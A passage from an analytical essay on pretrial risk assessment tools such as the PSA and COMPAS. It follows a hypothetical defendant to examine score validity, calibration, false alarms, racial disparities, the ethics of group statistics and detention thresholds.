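The missed hearing accounts for two of Dolan's three points for non-appearance. If it had happened 25 months ago, it would add only one point, and his score would be 3. If the court had set a new date without issuing a warrant or taking any similar step, it would add none, and his score would be 2. It makes no difference whether he was hiding from the court or had mixed up the date. Under the *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), staff may use only official records and nothing he tells them. His job and his sister's home, which the Manhattan interviewers of 1961 would have asked about, therefore do not count either.

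The robbery charge adds nothing to his scores for missed hearings and new arrests, but it supplies two of his three points towards the violence flag. The flag requires four points, so he would get it if he had any other case open. If the prosecutor later charged him only with stealing the phone, staff would have to rescore him, and he would have one point towards the flag.

Because the current charge counts for so little, people accused of violence often get low scores. In *The Public Safety Assessment, Preventive Detention, and Rebuttable Presumptions in Bernalillo County*, Ferguson, De La Cerda and colleagues (2021) found that 57.9 per cent of felony cases in which the scores led to a recommendation of release without supervision included a violent charge, compared with 39.6 per cent of all cases. Torrez and Luce complained about results like this. But people accused of violent felonies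 in the same county were slightly less likely than others to face a new charge, so the designers had some reason to leave the current charge out of the two main scores.

### What a score of 4 means

The PSA gives no probability for an individual, so a score of 4 out of 6 doesn't mean a four-in-six chance of missing court. The only way to learn what a 4 means is to see what happened to people who scored 4. Severson and colleagues did this for 10,872 felony cases in two of New Mexico's judicial districts. Lovins and Magnuson (2026), in *Validating the Public Safety Assessment in Multnomah County*, did it for 7,077 people in and around Portland, Oregon, who faced felony or misdemeanour charges.

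| Score | Missed court, New Mexico | Missed court, Oregon | New arrest or charge, New Mexico | New arrest, Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 14.5% | 8.0% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 16.8% | 25.5% | 12.2% | 15.7% |
| 3 | 27.2% | 27.8% | 20.3% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 36.7% | 35.3% | 28.1% | 25.9% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 43.6% | 34.0% | 30.1% |
| 6 | 51.5% | 43.2% | 40.4% | 32.4% |

Nearly two thirds of the people with Dolan's score for missed hearings did not miss a hearing. Between 12 and 16 per cent of those with his score for new arrests were arrested again before their case ended. Among people without the violence flag, about 5 per cent in New Mexico and 6 per cent in Oregon had a new arrest for violence.

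#### Discrimination

In this field, discrimination means a tool's ability to rank people correctly by risk. Researchers usually measure it with the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was arrested again had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not, with a tie counting as half. Tossing a coin would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

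Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021) reviewed 11 studies of six tools that courts use before trial in *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments*. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the AUCs in that review ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. If we pair a defendant who had the predicted outcome with one who did not, an AUC of 0.73 means the tool ranks about 27 of every 100 such pairs in the wrong order, and an AUC of 0.64 means it ranks about 36 wrongly.

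The PSA's results since then have varied by place and outcome. In New Mexico its AUC was 0.713 for missed court, 0.678 for new offences and 0.584 for the violence flag. In Oregon the AUCs were 0.633, 0.658 and 0.524. The violence flag in Oregon was thus barely better than chance, and officials in Multnomah County had decided from the start not to show it to judges, in case it misinformed them. The Oregon scores were also less accurate in felony cases such as Dolan's, with AUCs of 0.587 for missed court and 0.592 for new arrests. Lovins and Magnuson suggest this may be because felony cases last longer and involve more hearings, which gives people more chances to miss one.

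Reports often describe an AUC with a word such as "good" or "acceptable". Lovins and Magnuson call 0.633 acceptable, but the scale that Severson and colleagues use puts it on the border between poor and fair. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) sets no such thresholds, partly because researchers draw the lines in such different places.

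#### Calibration

The judge needs to know how likely Dolan is to be arrested. The AUC measures something else, which is how well the tool picks out the man who will be arrested from a pair in which only one will be. To estimate Dolan's own risk, the tool must be well calibrated, meaning that its predicted rates match what happens. If it gives each of 1,000 people a 10 per cent risk, about 100 of them should go on to be arrested. Doubling everyone's predicted risk would leave the AUC unchanged, because the order would stay the same, but the judge would think Dolan twice as likely to be arrested as he is.

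This kind of error happens. Fazel and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of sentencing tools, and only two reported calibration. Both were of Static-99, a tool for people convicted of sexual offences. In one, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. In the other, it predicted 1.3 times as many, but that study was small enough that the excess could be due to chance. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, a review of tools for patients leaving secure hospitals, found calibration figures in only one of 50 studies.

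Neither review explains why the figures are so rare. A likely reason is that researchers can calculate an AUC from the order of the scores alone, but they need a predicted rate to check calibration, and the PSA doesn't supply one. A local study can attach a rate to each score, but that rate may not hold elsewhere. The highest score for new arrests corresponded to a rate of 40 per cent in New Mexico and 32 per cent in Oregon, although some of that gap probably reflects different mixes of cases and different ways of counting a new offence.

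### False alarms when violence is rare

Even a tool that ranks people fairly well will raise many false alarms about a rare event. In an invented example, a court releases 1,000 people, 30 of whom will be charged with a violent crime before their trial. A tool flags 100 of the 1,000 as dangerous, including 12 of the 30, so the other 88 are false alarms.

| | New violent charge | No new violent charge | Total |
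|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 88 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Of the 100 people the tool flags, 88 will face no violent charge, so the false-positive share is 88 per cent. The false-positive rate divides the same 88 people by all 970 who will face no violent charge, which gives only about 9 per cent. The company selling the tool could truthfully cite the 9 per cent, and a defence lawyer could truthfully cite the 88 per cent. A judge who is thinking of jailing someone because of the flag should use the lawyer's figure, because that person is one of the 100 flagged.

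The flag is still somewhat informative. People with it are six times as likely as the rest to face a violent charge (12 per cent against 2 per cent), and its AUC would be about 0.65, which is within the range for real pretrial tools. There are so many false alarms mainly because the base rate, the share of the whole group who will face a violent charge, is only 3 per cent. If the base rate were 30 per cent, and the tool still caught 40 per cent of those people and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the rest, the false-positive share would fall to about 35 per cent.

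Quoting the tool's overall accuracy would hide all this. The tool is right about 894 of the 1,000 people, but someone who predicted that nobody would be violent would be right about 970 while identifying none of the violent offenders.

The real violence flag in New Mexico did about as badly. Of the people it flagged, 87.3 per cent had no new violent offence on record, and the published counts imply that it flagged only about 28 per cent of the people who did have one. The base rate of new violent offences was about 6 per cent there and in Oregon. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) report in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* that arrests for violence on release are typically rarer, from under 1 per cent to 3 per cent. Each place has its own list of violent offences, which may explain some of the difference. Wherever the true rate is lower than New Mexico's, a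 flag of the same quality would produce an even higher share of false alarms.

### What the records cannot show

Like the study of New Mexico's proposed presumptions, these figures count arrests or charges rather than crimes, so they miss unreported crimes and include mistaken arrests. They also depend on how heavily the police patrol an area. If two men behave in the same way, the one whose street the police patrol more often is more likely to have a record, and so a higher score, and is also more likely to be arrested again. The tool would then look accurate partly because it predicts where the police will be, a problem that also affects comparisons of error rates between racial groups. Desmarais and colleagues, who defend pretrial tools, want researchers to test the tools against convictions, filed charges and people's own reports of what they did, as well as arrests.

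Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies of missed hearings, because these depend less on the police. But they do depend on how the court responds to absences. A judge who usually sets a new date after an absence will have fewer recorded failures to appear than a colleague who issues a warrant, even if the same number of people miss court.

The records may also be in poor condition. Severson and colleagues began with 53,268 cases to test the PSA across New Mexico but could use only about a fifth of them, in large part because jail release logs, some of them handwritten, were missing or unreliable. They say they left out people who stayed in jail throughout, yet they list only 83.4 per cent of the remaining sample as released. If some of the others were in jail all along, they had no chance to miss court or commit a crime outside, and the New Mexico rates for both are too low.

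#### The people in jail

A more basic difficulty is that nobody can observe what people in jail would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose that 100 men have the same scores as Dolan. The judge releases 80, and the police arrest eight of them again. She jails the other 20 because of something the PSA doesn't record, such as a threat to a witness. A researcher might assume that the 20 would have offended at the same rate as the 80, and so expect two more arrests. But there might have been ten if the judge was right about the threats, or one if she was just reacting to rudeness, and the records would be the same either way.

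A prediction can be hard to check even for people who are released. If a man with a high risk score wears an electronic tag and stays out of trouble, the score may have been wrong, or the tag may have deterred him.

### Comparing tools with judges

A judge's estimate has the same problems as a tool's, and usually nobody checks it. Desmarais and colleagues therefore argue that a tool should be compared with a judge working unaided, not with perfect foresight. They cite decades of research in which statistical predictions did better than human ones. Judges may also consider fewer factors than they think they do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2001 experiment in which a rule with only two factors best described most participants' bail decisions. A study of two British courts later found the same pattern. If judges are in effect using two factors, they have little basis for objecting that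 the PSA uses only nine.

In laboratory tests, people have sometimes predicted as well as the tools. In a 2018 experiment by Dressel and Farid, members of the public predicted about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. But the researchers told them after each guess whether they were right, and judges don't get that feedback. People did considerably worse in later experiments without it. All these participants also read short, relevant summaries, whereas a judge has to pick out what matters from police reports, lawyers' speeches and how the accused behaves in court.

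#### Simulated gains from an algorithm

Any comparison of an algorithm with real judges must deal with the selective labels problem. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), and later Angelova and colleagues (2025), developed ways to do this. Kleinberg and colleagues, whose method Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, used bail cases that a court had assigned to judges at random. Suppose one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter judge releases 80. Because the cases were assigned at random, the two groups of defendants should be much alike. The extra ten whom the lenient judge released therefore give some idea of what the stricter judge's detainees would have done if released. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions.

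Kleinberg and colleagues then trained a machine-learning model to predict who would fail on release, and simulated a court that followed it. Following the model could have reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the number jailed by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mostly means missed hearings, so the first figure does not mean that offences such as robbery would have fallen by a quarter.

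The same study found that judges released people with a 75 per cent predicted risk almost as often as people with a 48 per cent risk. Stricter judges jailed additional people at every level of risk instead of concentrating on the riskiest. Judges also tended to release high-risk people facing minor charges and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. The judge in Dolan's case may be inclined to make the second mistake, giving the robbery charge more weight than a fairly thin record. A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, presumably because it copied their general approach without their inconsistencies.

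A judge who jailed someone with a low risk of missing court may have had a different aim from the model's. Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and still estimated that at least 20 per cent of them made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide the cases where those mistakes occurred improved the results. Whether letting it decide every case would also have improved them depends on how much one minds jailing people compared with letting some offend.

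#### A court where the judges did better

Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable result for the PSA itself. In the court they studied, judges could choose only release on a signature, a small cash bond or a large one. Recommendations drawn from the PSA were wrong about new offences more often than the decisions judges made alone. They also had a higher false-positive rate, so following them would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it.

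This doesn't contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, who tested a different algorithm. They built a machine-learning model for their own study, while the PSA adds up nine facts with rounded weights from national data. They also mostly measured missed hearings, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues measured new offences. Judges in the two places may have differed in skill, or in how much they could learn about the accused from outside the data.

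The comparisons also treated harshness differently. When Kleinberg and colleagues calculated the reduction in crime, they limited the number of people jailed under their model to the number the judges had jailed, so the model could not do badly by being too strict. With the PSA, officials have to decide which scores should lead to a cash bond, and if they set that level too low, the recommendations will be too harsh even when the scores rank people well.

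So the judge has good reason to doubt her own instincts about Dolan, but the large gains that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated are not evidence that the PSA would do better. In Oregon, its scores ranked people facing felony charges by risk only a little better than chance. To find out whether to prefer the PSA's estimates to hers, her court will have to test them on its own cases.

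## Deciding whether group statistics may count against one person

Ray Dolan's score of 4 for missed hearings is based on his own record, but it is interpreted by what other people with that score did. Ashworth and Zedner want a court that calls someone dangerous to judge him as an individual, not simply as a member of a group with certain characteristics. In a passage quoted in *Punitive and preventive justice in an era of profiling*, they say the state must "treat persons as responsible moral agents" even as it protects the public. Dolan's lawyer could reasonably ask whether a court can treat him that way while relying on any score.

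The philosopher Renée Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, sets out the reasoning behind every such score. A certain fraction of the people in the data who share Dolan's features missed court, so the judge should be about that confident that Dolan will too. Better data might change the fraction, but the judge would still be predicting Dolan's behaviour from other people's.

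### The complaint that a score describes other people

Human Rights Watch objects that courts using risk tools jail people largely because of what others have done. Dolan had no control over whether other defendants turned up for their hearings.

But a judge without a score also relies on other people's behaviour. If she releases Dolan because he has a job and lives with his sister, she is assuming that people with jobs and families usually come back. She learned this from earlier defendants, and nobody can check how many she remembers or whether they were like Dolan. Detaining him under a rule that covers everyone charged with robbery also means judging him by a group. She worries even about a threat against a witness partly because people who make threats sometimes carry them out. If generalising were always wrong, she could use almost no evidence about what a defendant will do.

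More personal detail would not settle the matter either. Jorgensen cites the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt for the point that statistics can fit a decision to a person more closely than broad legal categories do. Even if a formula used a hundred facts about Dolan, he might still have a good complaint about being jailed because of it.

### The reference class problem

Dolan belongs to many groups, which have different rates of new charges. Suppose he lives in Albuquerque. Of everyone the county's courts released on felony charges, 18 per cent faced a new charge. The figure was 14 per cent for those accused of a violent felony, and 12 per cent for people in the two New Mexico districts that tested the PSA who had his score for new arrests. None of these figures is a rate for Dolan himself. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between them the reference class problem.

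A federal appeals court faced a similar difficulty in *United States v. Shonubi* (1997). Charles Shonubi had smuggled heroin on eight trips, but officials had weighed only the drugs from the last one. Prosecutors estimated the total for sentencing from the average amount seized from other smugglers who used the same method and were caught at the same airport. The court rejected the estimate because the figures concerned drug trafficking generally, not Shonubi himself. Prosecutors could have compared him with smugglers at every airport, or only with those on their eighth trip, and reached a different total.

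Supporters of risk tools reply that more detailed data would narrow the group, which helps up to a point. The judge learns more about Dolan from a group of 24-year-olds with one theft conviction, one missed hearing and a steady job than from a group of all defendants. But suppose the records contain only 15 such men, three of whom missed court. The rate is 20 per cent, and one more absence would have made it 27. If the judge keeps adding facts, the group will eventually contain only Dolan, and it will have no rate until his case is over.

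Statistical models deal with the shortage by using the whole sample to estimate how much each fact matters. Someone must still choose which facts to include and how to combine them, so choosing a model replaces choosing a group. Researchers can tell which models are better by testing whether their predictions come true. The judge can therefore use a group rate as evidence, but she should not call it Dolan's own risk, and his lawyer should be free to argue that a different group fits him better.

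### Jorgensen's argument about control

Dolan cannot change the fact that he is 24 or that he missed a hearing. Jorgensen quotes Barbara Underwood, who argued in 1979 that predictions based on facts beyond a person's control are the greatest threat to autonomy. This objection would apply even if everyone agreed on the right group and the prediction was very accurate.

Jorgensen explains what the right to be treated as an individual protects. She finds in Duff and Walen the view that the state must presume people law-abiding until their own conduct shows otherwise. She thinks this is correct but incomplete, because it would not limit the use of statistics once a court had convicted someone. She also considers a right to an explanation, which would help people challenge the state's decisions. She concludes that these ideas reflect a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of criminal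 law.

She argues that law is valuable because public rules let people know what the state expects and stay out of trouble by complying. The state undermines this if it makes someone's life worse because other people with the same features broke the law. A lower crime rate benefits the public but does not cancel the harm to Dolan, and robberies by other men do not weaken his claim to be left alone. Officials must therefore be able to justify their methods to each person those methods harm, and not only by pointing to the average result.

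From this she draws three conditions for using any fact as a predictor:

- **Control.** People must have a real chance to avoid having the feature.
- **Transparency.** They must be able to find out that officials use it, and roughly how.
- **Burdens.** If the use of a feature imposes extra burdens that people cannot avoid, the benefits to those same people must outweigh them.

The PSA does fairly well on transparency, because anyone can read how it assigns points. COMPAS does badly, because its maker keeps the details secret. The PSA's record on control is mixed. Dolan could not control his age, but he could have avoided his theft conviction by not stealing, assuming he was guilty. He could have avoided missing court if he chose to stay away, but not if he was in hospital. He could have avoided the robbery charge only if he took the phone, which the trial has yet to decide. Where he could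 not have avoided a fact, the burdens condition applies, and it is hard to see what benefit to Dolan could outweigh months in jail.

Jorgensen concludes that the right rules out the most common uses of these tools in bail cases. She is more hopeful about using them for financial crime, where extra scrutiny mostly falls on people who can easily bear it.

Some officials prefer to keep predictors secret so that people can't manipulate their scores. Jorgensen replies that manipulation is harmless when the only way to improve a score is to do what the law requires. If Dolan attends every hearing just to keep his score down, the court is no worse off.

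Her control condition is a greater obstacle to accurate prediction, because it would forbid the use of age. She reports that COMPAS, which can draw on up to 137 features, is right about 68 per cent of the time, and that a simple formula using only age and number of past convictions did at least as well. She accepts that a tool that met her conditions might therefore predict very little, and says it is unclear whether such a tool would be worth using.

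Quarantine is a harder case for the burdens condition, because it mainly benefits people other than the confined traveller. Jorgensen could reply that her conditions apply only to criminal law, but a government that follows *Salerno* would say that detention before trial is regulation too. It seems better to allow an exception for dangers that are grave and nearly certain. That exception does not support jailing Dolan on the ground that young men are arrested more often than old ones.

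### Evidence that does not track what he will do

A film of Dolan taking the phone would probably not exist if he had not taken it, but his risk score would be the same today whether or not he was going to rob someone next month. The philosophers David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher argued in 2012 that courts distrust statistical evidence because it doesn't vary with the fact it is supposed to prove.

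Jorgensen adds a requirement she calls resilience. Before the state harms someone, its confidence should be high enough, and a little more information should be unlikely to bring that confidence below the required level. A prediction based on a few facts on file usually fails this test. Learning why Dolan missed court could be enough to change the judge's mind about him.

The usual reply is that a forecast, unlike a verdict, can only be probabilistic. A past robbery leaves witnesses and perhaps a stolen phone, but a judge has no such evidence of a robbery that might happen next month. If she could act only on evidence that depended on whether the future event happens, she could never detain anyone as a precaution, even a man on his way to the airport with a false passport.

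This is a good reason to accept probabilities, but not to treat all evidence for them as equal. The false passport is evidence that the man already plans to leave, because he would be very unlikely to have it if he meant to stay for his trial. A score of 4 gives the judge no evidence about whether Dolan has such a plan.

### What a hearing can add

The Bail Project's *On Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools (Algorithms)* calls for individual hearings with real evidence in place of scores. Suppose Dolan gets one, and his lawyer shows that he missed court because his sister was in hospital and that he called the clerk the next morning. The judge now has a reason to give the missed hearing little weight. She is still generalising, because she assumes that people who call the next morning are not trying to escape, but her generalisation concerns what he did and why.

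The hearing also makes her estimate more resilient, because both sides have had a chance to raise the facts most likely to change it. The lawyer can argue for a better comparison, which eases the reference class problem but does not remove it. However, the hearing can strengthen the objection about control. The prosecutor might point out that Dolan is about to lose his job, or that his sister may have to move. These facts may well predict missed hearings, but jailing him for them would punish him for bad luck.

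So a hearing is an answer only if there are limits on what may count against the defendant there. A sensible limit would require evidence of something he has done or is planning that bears on the feared event, such as hiding from the court or threatening the witness. Group statistics could then help the judge decide how worried to be about that conduct, but they should not replace the evidence of it. Dolan's score of 4 is informative but would not be enough by itself.

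Jorgensen doubts that statistics should count freely even in a person's favour, though nobody complains of being released. If courts release people with low scores, the benefit goes mostly to people without the usual signs of disadvantage, and those left in jail are poorer and have less political influence.

### How policing and poverty enter the score

Heavy policing gives people longer records, and so higher scores, even if they behave no differently from people elsewhere. Harcourt's *Against Prediction* (2007) explains how this effect can reinforce itself, which he calls a ratchet. Suppose 100 men in each of two neighbourhoods carry illegal guns. Police patrol one twice as heavily and catch 40 men there and 20 in the other. If they use these arrests to plan next year's patrols, they will again send twice as many officers to the first neighbourhood. After two years, 80 men there may have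 records, compared with 40 in the other, although the same number carried guns in each.

Harcourt also warns that profiling can increase crime overall if people outside the profile offend more once police stop watching them. That matters less for bail, since few people think about their bail score before committing a crime. His other warning, which applies more directly to bail, is that prediction tools change people's idea of what criminal justice is for, because officials start to value what the tools can measure. A judge who receives a score for missed hearings may stop asking whether the defendant is likely to flee.

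Heavier policing can also make a tool less accurate for one group than another. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, imagines two groups in which 3 per cent of people will commit a violent offence. A tool counts ten risk markers, such as past arrests. Among people who will not be violent, each marker appears in 15 per cent of the lightly policed group and 35 per cent of the heavily policed one. The tool flags 62 per cent of the people who will be violent in each group, but it also flags 1.1 per cent of those who will not be in the lightly policed group and 14.8 per cent in the heavily policed one. As a result, 36 per cent of flags in the lightly policed group are false alarms, compared with 89 per cent in the heavily policed group.

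Pollanen chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and real tools do much worse than the 36 per cent. But COMPAS records from Broward County, Florida, fit the pattern. Black defendants averaged 3.54 risk factors and white defendants 1.96, and their false-positive rates for violence were 14.2 and 4.9 per cent respectively. The records do not show how much of that gap came from policing.

Poverty raises scores too. Some tools count unemployment directly, and any tool that counts missed hearings gives higher scores to people who missed them because they had no car or childcare. Human Rights Watch adds that people the police arrest more often have more hearings to miss.

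### Why measures of fairness conflict

COMPAS became the best-known example of racial disparity in 2016, when journalists at ProPublica analysed its scores in Broward County. Jorgensen cites a later analysis which found that, among people who were not arrested again, COMPAS had wrongly rated 40.4 per cent of black defendants and 25.4 per cent of white defendants as likely to be rearrested. Among those who were arrested again, it had wrongly rated 30.9 per cent of black defendants and 47.9 per cent of white defendants as unlikely to be. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups.

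Both sides could be right. The table shows two groups of 1,000 released people, with each person scored high or low by a hypothetical tool.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 300 | 200 |
| Given a high score | 500 | 250 |
| High score, arrested again | 250 | 125 |
| Low score, arrested again | 50 | 75 |
| False-positive share | 50% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 36% | 16% |
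| Share of those arrested again whom the tool missed | 17% | 38% |

The tool is equally well calibrated for both groups: in each, a high score means a 50 per cent chance of arrest and a low score means 10 per cent. Yet among people who are not arrested, those in Group A are more than twice as likely to have a high score as those in Group B.

The following equation shows why:

False-positive rate = (arrested ÷ not arrested) × (false alarms ÷ correct flags) × share of those arrested whom the tool catches

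For Group A this is 300/700 × 250/250 × 250/300, or about 36 per cent. If a high score is equally reliable in both groups, the middle term is the same for both. If the tool also gives high scores to the same share of the people who are arrested, the last term is the same too. The first term differs whenever the groups have different base rates, so the false-positive rates must then differ too. Only a tool that made no mistakes could avoid this conflict. Pollanen credits Alexandra Chouldechova with proving the conflict in 2017, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues with extending it to other definitions of fairness.

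To equalise false-positive rates, the court could flag only about 220 of the 500 high scorers in Group A, which would lower that group's rate to 16 per cent. But it would then treat the other 280 as safe although their risk was also 50 per cent, and it would miss about 64 per cent of the people in Group A who were later arrested, a far larger share than in Group B.

Judges have good reason to want calibration. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that without it, they would have to read "high risk" differently for black and white defendants. But a tool that is calibrated for arrests may not be calibrated for crimes. Suppose 360 people in each group commit a crime, and police catch 300 of them in Group A but only 200 in Group B. Suppose also that half of the high scorers in each group are arrested. If police are equally likely to catch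 offenders with high and low scores within each group, then 60 per cent of Group A's high scorers are offenders, compared with 90 per cent of Group B's. The same score therefore exaggerates the danger from Group A relative to Group B, even though it is calibrated for arrests.

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue that the accuracy lost to fairness rules is accuracy in predicting arrests, and that nobody has reliable data on who commits crimes. They are responding to critics who say that the lost accuracy puts the public at risk. They also find that common models amplify the racial bias in the COMPAS data. They think correcting for this could improve predictions of violent crime, but that is harder to establish because the records of violent crime also come largely from arrests.

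### Whether a disparity condemns the tool or the power to detain

*An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells, 2023) compared the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument with judges in Prince William County, Virginia. The instrument counts unemployment and drug use as well as criminal history. The data covered 1,990 people, all black or white, accused of misdemeanours, drunk driving or firearm offences.

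| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended detention | 189 (19.1%) | 70 (7.0%) |
| Judge ordered detention | 587 (59.5%) | 451 (45.0%) |

The tool was 2.7 times as likely to recommend detention for a black defendant as for a white one, whereas judges were only 1.3 times as likely to order it. But if judges had followed the tool exactly, they would have jailed 398 fewer black defendants and 381 fewer white ones.

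Hochstedler Webb and colleagues also estimate that judges detained 51.4 per cent of the black defendants who would have caused no trouble on release, and 39.7 per cent of the white ones. These estimates are much weaker than the counts, because the data did not record what anyone did after release. They inferred who would have failed from past missed hearings, unemployment, drug history and violent arrests, and assumed that race made no further difference. Their model also implies that the tool recommended release for 99.6 per cent of the people who would have caused no trouble. Tests of other pretrial tools against real outcomes have found nothing close to that, which is a reason to doubt the model.

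Jorgensen would be wary of the smaller jail population. She says that once detention falls mainly on people with little political power, the majority can ignore it, so a partial reform may be worse than none. This is a real danger, but it is hard to tell nearly 400 black defendants that they should stay in jail because their release might make voters less interested in reform.

If a tool adds bias that was not in the records, that is a reason to fix it or stop using it. But much of the disparity comes from the records themselves, and a judge who reads them without a tool will see the same arrests and missed hearings. Mayson argued in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that the deeper problem is prediction itself, because any method that learns from an unequal past will reproduce that inequality in its predictions.

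How much this matters depends on what the court does with the prediction. If a high score led only to a reminder and a free ride to court, Group A would get more of both, and few people would call that unjust. The disparity becomes a serious wrong when a high score leads to jail. It is therefore at least as strong an objection to the power to detain people because of their records as it is to the tool. The same objection would apply to a judge who ignored the score but jailed Dolan because of the same record.

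## Setting the level of risk that permits detention

The judge may now have an estimate of Ray Dolan's risk that she is willing to rely on. Like most defendants, he has no violence flag on the PSA. About 5 or 6 per cent of defendants without the flag in the New Mexico and Oregon studies had a new arrest for violence before their case ended. She still has to decide whether 5 per cent is enough to jail him. A better risk tool might put the figure at 4 or 7 per cent, but two judges who agreed on the figure could still disagree about detaining him, because one thinks a robbery is far worse than three months in jail and the other does not. Data about defendants cannot resolve that disagreement, which is about how much liberty the state may take for how much safety.

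In a University of Virginia School of Law podcast interview, *Common Law S4 Ep 7*, Megan Stevenson, an economist who teaches law, says that where to draw the lines between low, moderate and high risk is "ultimately the most important question". Somebody has already drawn those lines in any tool that sorts people into such groups. A judge who detains everyone in the top group is adopting that person's cutoff for high risk, perhaps without knowing what it is.

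### What the standard of proof leaves open

In federal courts and in New Mexico, prosecutors must prove danger by clear and convincing evidence. This standard sets how sure the judge must be, but doesn't specify how dangerous the person must be to be detained.

Suppose records of a million people just like Dolan show that 3 per cent of them commit a violent crime within three months. The judge can then be almost certain that Dolan's risk is about 3 per cent. If the law counts a 2 per cent risk as a danger, the prosecutor has easily proved that Dolan is dangerous, but if it requires a 50 per cent risk, the same records show that he falls far short of it. The standard of proof is the same in both cases, and it doesn't help the judge choose between 2 per cent and 50.

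The standard could instead require the judge to be clearly convinced that Dolan will commit a crime. She would then need a probability well above one half. Even the PSA's highest score for new arrests corresponds to an arrest rate of only 32 to 40 per cent, so courts could hardly ever detain anyone based on a score.

The constitutional test is no more precise. Under *Salerno*, the government may detain someone when its interest in safety outweighs his interest in liberty, but the Court did not explain how to weigh them. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson tried to work out what this test would require if courts took it seriously. They knew of no statute or court that had tied a numerical probability to a defined period of time.

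A usable threshold must specify the probability of harm, the type of harm and the period in which it might occur. A 10 per cent chance of a robbery in the next two weeks is much more alarming than a 10 per cent chance over the next two years, and a 10 per cent chance of shoplifting is no reason to jail anyone. In The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, Stevenson and Mayson therefore ask lawmakers to specify all three.

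### Low probabilities behind "high risk"

Officials often use a risk label where the law should set a numerical threshold. Stevenson and Mayson cite a validation study of COMPAS in which people in the highest risk group had a 2.5 per cent chance of arrest for a violent offence within a month. A court that jailed 40 of them for a month would expect to prevent one such offence, and the other 39 would have gone the month without an arrest for violence.

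"High risk" can be a fair description of a defendant compared with other defendants. If the average defendant's chance is 0.5 per cent, someone with a 2.5 per cent chance is five times as risky. But a judge deciding whether to jail him needs to know how likely he is to hurt someone, and she could easily take "high risk" to mean something closer to a 50 per cent chance.

The word "violent" can also mislead. Slobogin (2023), in *Presumptive Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, notes that many places treat a PSA score of 5 or 6 as high risk. He cites research from New Mexico in which about 5 per cent of people who scored 5 or 6 for new arrests faced a new charge for a violent crime, mostly felonies of the lowest degree. At most 0.2 per cent were charged with a violent felony of the first degree. The typical new charge is therefore much less serious than the killing or rape that someone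 who hears "high risk of violence" will probably picture.

### The harm-balancing test

On Stevenson and Mayson's reading, *Salerno* calls for a comparison of costs and benefits, so detention must at least prevent more harm than it causes. We can write this as a test. The judge may detain someone only if:

probability of the harm × share of it that detention prevents × badness of the harm > harm of the detention

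The probability is the chance that the person, if released, would cause the harm during the time he would otherwise have been detained. Days of jail are the simplest measure of badness. Suppose a robbery is as bad for the victim as 900 days in jail would be for the person detained, and 90 days of detention would be certain to prevent it. The threshold is then 90 ÷ 900, or 10 per cent. If a robbery is only as bad as 60 days in jail, the threshold is 90 ÷ 60, or 150 per cent, so the judge could not justify the detention even if she were certain the robbery would happen.

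The table gives the threshold for 90 days of detention on several assumptions.

| A robbery is as bad as | Threshold if jail always prevents it | Threshold if jail prevents it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 days in jail | 5% | 10% |
| 900 days in jail | 10% | 20% |
| 300 days in jail | 30% | 60% |
| 60 days in jail | No probability is enough | No probability is enough |

The last column matters because jail doesn't always prevent the harm. Prisoners attack one another, and a man who would have robbed someone in March may do it in July, after his release.

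To justify jailing Dolan for 90 days on a 5 per cent risk, the judge would have to think that the feared crime was as bad as 1,800 days in jail (nearly five years) and that jail would certainly prevent it. Even this calculation overstates the prosecutor's case, because the 5 per cent covers the whole period until the case ends and includes violent offences less serious than robbery.

If the risk is spread evenly over time, detaining someone for twice as long prevents twice as much crime but also does twice as much harm, so longer detention is no easier to justify. A 10 per cent risk over 90 days, for example, justifies 90 days of detention no better than a 3.3 per cent risk over 30 days justifies 30 days. Short detentions are easiest to justify when the danger is concentrated in the next few days, for instance when a man has just threatened his brother and is likely to calm down.

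The same test applies to missed hearings. About 36 per cent of people with Dolan's score miss court. If a missed hearing delays the case by a week, and we count that delay as equal to one day in jail, even a certain absence would not justify two days in jail. Permanent flight is far worse, because the trial is lost altogether. Suppose we count that loss as equal to 900 days in jail, and Dolan has a 3 per cent chance of vanishing, roughly the share of felony defendants in the federal figures who were still missing after a year. Preventing that would justify 27 days in jail, but not 90.

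The threshold now depends on the figure of 900 days, which is invented. Mayson's earlier calculation in dollars doesn't help much, because it almost certainly undervalues liberty.

### Stevenson and Mayson's survey

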